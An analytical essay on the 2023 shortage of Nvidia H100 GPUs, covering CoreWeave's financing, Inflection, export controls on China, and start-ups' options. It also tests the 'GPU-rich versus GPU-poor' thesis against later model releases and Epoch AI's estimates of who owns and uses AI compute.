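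A hypothetical example with plausible terms shows why lenders accepted this. Suppose a server with eight H100s costs $370,000 and a customer agrees to pay $2.50 per GPU per hour for three years. The contract brings in about $526,000. If lenders provide $280,000 at 14 percent interest, CoreWeave repays about $345,000 over three years, leaving about $180,000 for electricity, hosting and its own share of the purchase price. If the customer goes bankrupt after one year, CoreWeave still owes about $200,000, which the lenders can recover if the used server sells for a little over half its original price.

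A lender's main security was the rental contract. H100s also looked like safe collateral in 2023, since second-hand ones were selling for more than new ones. But GPUs lose value as better ones appear, so a lender that relied on resale alone would have been betting on how long the shortage lasted. Lenders also depended on Nvidia's allocation, because a rental contract was worth little to them if the chips never arrived.

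The 40,000 H100s CoreWeave had reportedly booked would have cost $1.85 billion at $370,000 a server, so the loan could have paid for all of them, but not for the buildings and networking as well. Much of the money went back to Nvidia for chips. This circular financing has since grown. In the 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and guaranteed up to $6.3 billion of its business. Such arrangements may expose Nvidia to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026).

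### Inflection's 22,000 GPUs

Inflection AI was better placed than most start-ups to get H100s. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman, and it made a chatbot called Pi. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia, and announced that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave. Nvidia had a stake in both Inflection, which would use the chips, and CoreWeave, which would run them. A cloud executive gave Pascal this cluster as an example of how Nvidia guarantees GPUs to rising AI companies it is close to.

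Suleyman told Pascal that all 22,000 H100s would be working by December. By Pascal's count, Inflection had already used about 3,500 H100s to train a model comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It trained its next model, Inflection-2, on 5,000. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent as much training compute.

Less than two weeks later, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft and took most of the staff with them. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection stopped trying to compete with ChatGPT and began selling AI to businesses.

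H100s let Inflection, which had about 70 employees, train competitive models within two years of its founding, and they probably helped it raise money. But its chatbot, Pi, had far fewer users than ChatGPT, with about a million a day in early 2024, compared with the 100 million a week that ChatGPT had reached the previous autumn. Inflection had no large source of revenue to pay for the next, more expensive model, and Microsoft could offer its founders more compute than they could rent. Access to H100s may have made the company more dependent on its backers, since a cluster of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars whether or not anyone uses the product.

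### The Gulf states and China

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates together wanted to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs in 2023, according to Patel and colleagues. In August the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 H100s through a public university, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, and that the Emirates had secured thousands of Nvidia chips. An Emirati state institute had already trained Falcon-40B, one of the best open models of the time. These purchases were large for research institutions but small compared with those of the American companies. For example, 3,000 H100s is 2 percent of Omdia's estimate for Meta.

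Chinese companies wanted far more, but US law barred Nvidia from selling them the H100 without a licence. The export rules of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded both a limit on computing power and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia made versions that stayed under the second limit. The A800 was an A100 with its links to other chips slowed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and the H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. For AI work, each chip on its own calculated about as fast as the original, and the slower links mattered mainly in large training runs. Tencent's 50,000 "H100s" in Omdia's estimate were presumably H800s.

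According to Patel and colleagues in July 2023, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was "supposedly" ordering more than $1 billion worth of A800s and H800s. They thought Chinese companies were buying for models already under way and stocking up before Washington tightened the rules. The Financial Times reported $5 billion in orders from four Chinese companies, but that figure includes ByteDance, so the two amounts should not be added together. Only about $1 billion of the $5 billion was due for delivery in 2023.

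On 17 October 2023 the US government replaced the limit on data exchange with limits based on computing power, which covered both the A800 and the H800. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rules were due to take effect in 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately. Nvidia could no longer deliver the outstanding Chinese orders without a licence.

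Nvidia told investors that China and the other affected countries had provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue, and that growth elsewhere would more than make up for the loss. This was a safe prediction during a shortage, because Nvidia could now use the capacity that had gone to Chinese buyers to supply customers who were still waiting. The H800 used the same processor, memory and packaging as the H100.

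### What smaller start-ups did

Most start-ups had no allocation from Nvidia and rented GPUs from a company that had one. Pascal reported that start-ups training their own models were signing three-year contracts with GPU clouds, paying $10 million to $50 million for between a few hundred and a few thousand GPUs. At $2 per GPU per hour, $50 million pays for about 950 GPUs for three years, so the contracts for thousands must have had much lower rates or cost more than Pascal reported.

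Established companies mostly stayed with the cloud provider they already used, but start-ups in a hurry went wherever GPUs were available. Prices varied widely. Oracle quoted one customer close to $4 an hour for an A100, nearly twice what Google asked for the same hardware and length of contract. Some start-ups bought servers and paid a data centre to house them. Nvidia offered start-ups about $50,000 off each DGX server, for up to eight servers. Eight servers contained 64 H100s, enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a large one from scratch.

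A three-year contract secured a start-up's GPUs, but the start-up had to keep paying even if its product failed or rental prices fell. By October 2025, new customers could rent an H100 for $1.70 an hour. One cloud executive thought it plausible that some of the start-ups that had raised huge sums would fold, which would put many A100s back on the market.

In June 2023 the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross announced Andromeda, a cluster of 2,512 H100s that reportedly cost about $100 million. Start-ups could avoid a long contract by booking all or part of it, with no minimum period. This suited companies that needed thousands of GPUs for a few weeks of training and then very few while they studied the results, because others could use the machines in between. Only companies that Friedman and Gross had funded could use the cluster, so the two investors, rather than Nvidia, decided who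 got access.

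## The "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" division, tested against what followed

Patel and Nishball (2023) introduced the terms "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" in the SemiAnalysis essay *Google Gemini Eats The World*. They doubted that companies with a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs could compete in AI at all, and predicted that the GPU-poor would fall further behind. Five companies now own most of the world's AI compute. But Chinese developers with much less compute have built models that trail the best by only a few months, and some of the companies that SemiAnalysis dismissed have done well.

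### The essay of 28 August 2023

Patel and Nishball described two groups, divided at about 20,000 A100 or H100 GPUs, with little in between. Researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Elon Musk's X would have the most GPUs per person, and a single researcher could use hundreds or thousands for a side project. Top researchers around San Francisco had started boasting about how many GPUs their employers had, and those numbers influenced where they chose to work. Meta was using its large H100 orders to recruit.

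The essay gives no reason for drawing the line at 20,000 GPUs, but Patel later said, in Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 A100s. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 20,000 H100s can match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about a month. A company with 2,000 would need ten months, and its rivals would probably have moved on to newer models by then.

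The GPU-poor included most start-ups and open-source researchers, as well as the well-known companies Hugging Face, Databricks and Together. Patel and Nishball complained that many of these researchers spent their time fine-tuning small models on chips with too little memory and chasing places on public leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. The essay recommended sparse models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and training on more than 10 trillion tokens.

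Sam Altman helped make the essay famous by mocking it. On X, he called its chart of Google's computing power an "internal marketing/recruiting chart", according to Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023). Patel replied that SemiAnalysis had made the chart using data from one of Google's suppliers, Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*. Other critics pointed out that five times the compute does not make a model five times better. The labels caught on anyway. The start-up Fal made "GPU rich" and "GPU poor" hats, which Latent Space called the most popular giveaway at its conference for AI engineers.

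### Five times GPT-4's compute

Patel and Nishball predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's training compute by a factor of five before the end of 2023. Google announced Ultra, its largest first-generation Gemini model, that December. Epoch AI estimates that training Ultra took about 2.4 times as much compute as training GPT-4.

| Model | Developer and release | Estimated training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
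|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Grok-3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 3.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |

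The prediction was probably too high, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule it out. Google did not publish Gemini Ultra's training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it partly from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested that method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the Gemini Ultra estimate is too low by that factor, the model used just over five times as much compute as GPT-4.

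Copies of the essay differ in their forecast for the end of 2024. The current page and an older copy on SemiAnalysis's website both give Google a clear path to 20 times GPT-4's compute, while *Google Gemini Eats The World*, the Lifeboat Foundation's undated repost of the opening, gives 100 times. SemiAnalysis may have lowered the number after publication, since the Lifeboat Foundation had no obvious reason to change it, but none of the copies mentions a correction.

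It is also unclear whether Google reached even the lower number. Epoch AI says only that Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in early 2025, probably took more than 10²⁵ operations. The first model on its list to pass 20 times GPT-4's compute was Grok-3, from Musk's xAI. No model on the list, which runs to about mid-2025, comes near 100 times.

### Hugging Face, Databricks and Together

Patel and Nishball wrote that Hugging Face and Together would be "left in the dust" because they could not afford to train even last-generation models for customers to adapt. The two companies' funding supports the point about cost. They had raised a few hundred million dollars between them, and at $370,000 for a server with eight H100s, $300 million buys about 6,500 GPUs and leaves nothing for salaries or electricity.

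But neither company needed to train its own large model, because other developers gave theirs away. Together rents out GPUs and runs open models for customers, and in February 2025 investors valued it at $3.3 billion. Epoch AI used Together to test Chinese models such as GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Hugging Face remained the main site for sharing open models. Nvidia has since moved to buy it, and the US Justice Department has questioned Nvidia about the deal.

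Patel and Nishball thought Databricks had better prospects if it spent far more on hardware. Databricks trained a large model, DBRX, on 3,072 H100s and released it in March 2024, but Meta released a stronger model, Llama 3, within weeks. Databricks then concentrated on helping companies use their own data with other developers' models. Its valuation rose from $43 billion in September 2023 to $62 billion in December 2024.

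Patel and Nishball therefore correctly predicted that these companies would not train leading models, but this did not ruin them as the two had expected. They had overlooked a large market, which SemiAnalysis itself has since documented. Its *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fireworks, a competitor of Together, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

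Having plenty of GPUs did not guarantee success either. Inflection, one of the six firms on the GPU-rich list, gave up competing with ChatGPT seven months after the essay appeared.

### Mistral and DeepSeek

The essay called European start-ups "completely uncompetitive" and said that Europe was choosing to stay GPU-poor. This was too harsh on Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, but roughly right about Europe as a whole. Mistral's sparse model Mixtral, released in December 2023, was among the best open models of its time, and in September 2025 the company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Mistral Large 2 matched GPT-4's training compute, but it came out 16 months after GPT-4 and used only about half the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1, released the same week. Mistral was also the only independent European developer on Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

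People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that the GPU-poor could compete. Patel and Nishball had expected China to keep racing ahead alongside the United States, so DeepSeek does not contradict their regional forecast, but it does challenge the importance they gave to the number of GPUs.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips, so the work took about 57 days. The report states that the cost leaves out earlier research and experiments.

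It also leaves out the price of the hardware. At $370,000 for eight GPUs, a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $95 million. DeepSeek had many more chips than that for research and for running its models. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for the Chinese market, and that its servers had cost well over $1 billion. If so, DeepSeek was GPU-rich by the 20,000-GPU threshold, or close to it.

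V3 was still remarkably efficient. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than a tenth of the estimate for its successor, GPT-4o. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5. DeepSeek achieved this with a sparse model and more than 10 trillion tokens of data, as Patel and Nishball had told the GPU-poor to do.

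### Chinese open-weight models in late 2026

The best Chinese models have kept close to the leading American ones. Most are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that by 3 December it was 93 days behind the leading closed models, based on when those models had reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

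Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Its data also show that the followers needed much less compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-5, released more than five months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Kimi K2.5 required, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

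Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues also preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests. They thought followers catch up partly by working out what the leaders did, and partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company that learns from the leaders this way can spend less on experiments, but it depends on others to run them first.

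A shortage of GPUs also limits how many people a company can serve. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Because Moonshot released the model's weights, other companies could run it on their own GPUs.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated since the 2023 shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's total in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

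No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI builds its estimate in stages:

1. It estimates how many AI chips each designer sold, mainly from revenue and average prices.
2. It divides Nvidia's sales among customers. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much each one buys. Microsoft's share in 2024 was about 21 percent and Meta's about 11 percent. Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' capital spending.
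3. It corrects for discounts. If hyperscalers buy half the chips and pay 10 percent less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 1.06, times as many chips as the average dollar.
4. It adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, then converts everything into H100-equivalents using each chip's top speed for 8-bit calculations.

The result depends on several guesses. It also uses analysts' 2024 shares for 2023, and measuring chips by top speed ignores differences in memory and software. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including the upper estimate would more than double China's share. The eight-point rise in the hyperscalers' share is large enough to suggest a real trend, but its exact size is uncertain.

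Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these came from its own chips, called TPUs. Patel and Nishball had called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world, and they were right about ownership.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a list of owners says little about which labs have the most compute to work with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading labs were using in December 2025:

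| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google's large lead disappears here because the company rents out about half of its AI compute through its cloud business and uses much of the rest for products such as recommendation systems.

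The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The labs' share would then be 38 percent. If chips take six months, only 12 million were operating and the share rises to about half. The remaining chips run smaller developers' models, social media feeds, image generators, robotics and many other applications.

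OpenAI's compute grew from roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 17 times that two years later. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a larger share of the world's compute, because both have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

Even so, a leading lab can run short of GPUs. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). It responded by renting a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from Musk's company, a direct competitor that had more GPUs than it needed.

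Renting computing power in a hurry was expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost far more than its long-term ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The loss also included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, so the adjusted profit margin, which excludes that charge, is a better guide to the contracts' effect. That margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of the short-term contracts. The drop is equivalent to about $680 million on the quarter's revenue of $17 billion.

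University researchers work with far fewer GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days*, a 2024 study led by Apoorv Khandelwal at Brown University, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. Pythia-1B, a small language model, had originally taken 64 GPUs three days to train, but the team found that four GPUs could train it in 18 days with better settings. Academics can therefore study how training works on small models, but a model of GPT-4's size would take thousands of times more computing power than they have. The survey was small, and it did not test whether the 2023 shortage had made access worse.

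### Did the shortage cause the concentration?

Differences in capital explain more of the concentration than the shortage does. The 20,000 H100s that made a company GPU-rich cost about $925 million, at $370,000 a server. Most start-ups could not have paid that even without a queue. The hyperscalers could pay it from their profits, and they have since increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year.

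The timing also counts against the shortage as the main cause. If scarcity had been keeping smaller buyers out, the hyperscalers' share should have fallen once waits for H100s shortened in 2024, but it rose. In-house chips account for part of their lead. The five companies own around 60 percent of the AI compute on Nvidia chips, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, which Nvidia did not allocate, bring their share of all AI compute to 71 percent.

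Scarcity may still have given GPU-rich companies a head start, because a company with GPUs in 2023 could hire researchers and win users while others waited. But Nvidia's early supply also helped a newcomer, CoreWeave, become a major owner of GPUs. Epoch AI's data series starts in 2024, after the worst of the shortage, so it cannot show how ownership changed during 2023.

### The largest training runs

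Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to five-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, though data on closed models are thin after early 2025. At that rate, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest model would have used between 3.0 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in training by February 2025. Grok-3 came out that month at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the shortage did not keep the largest training runs below the trend for long.

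The shortage may have delayed larger models. None of the models released in 2024 for which Epoch AI has an estimate used more compute than Gemini Ultra, and Grok-3 then used nine times as much. A company that received its H100s in late 2023 or 2024 still had to install them and train for months, which would produce a gap about as long as the one between Gemini Ultra and Grok-3. But OpenAI also had other priorities. Cloutier and colleagues note that it designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, although having too few GPUs for its users would also have been a good reason to do so.
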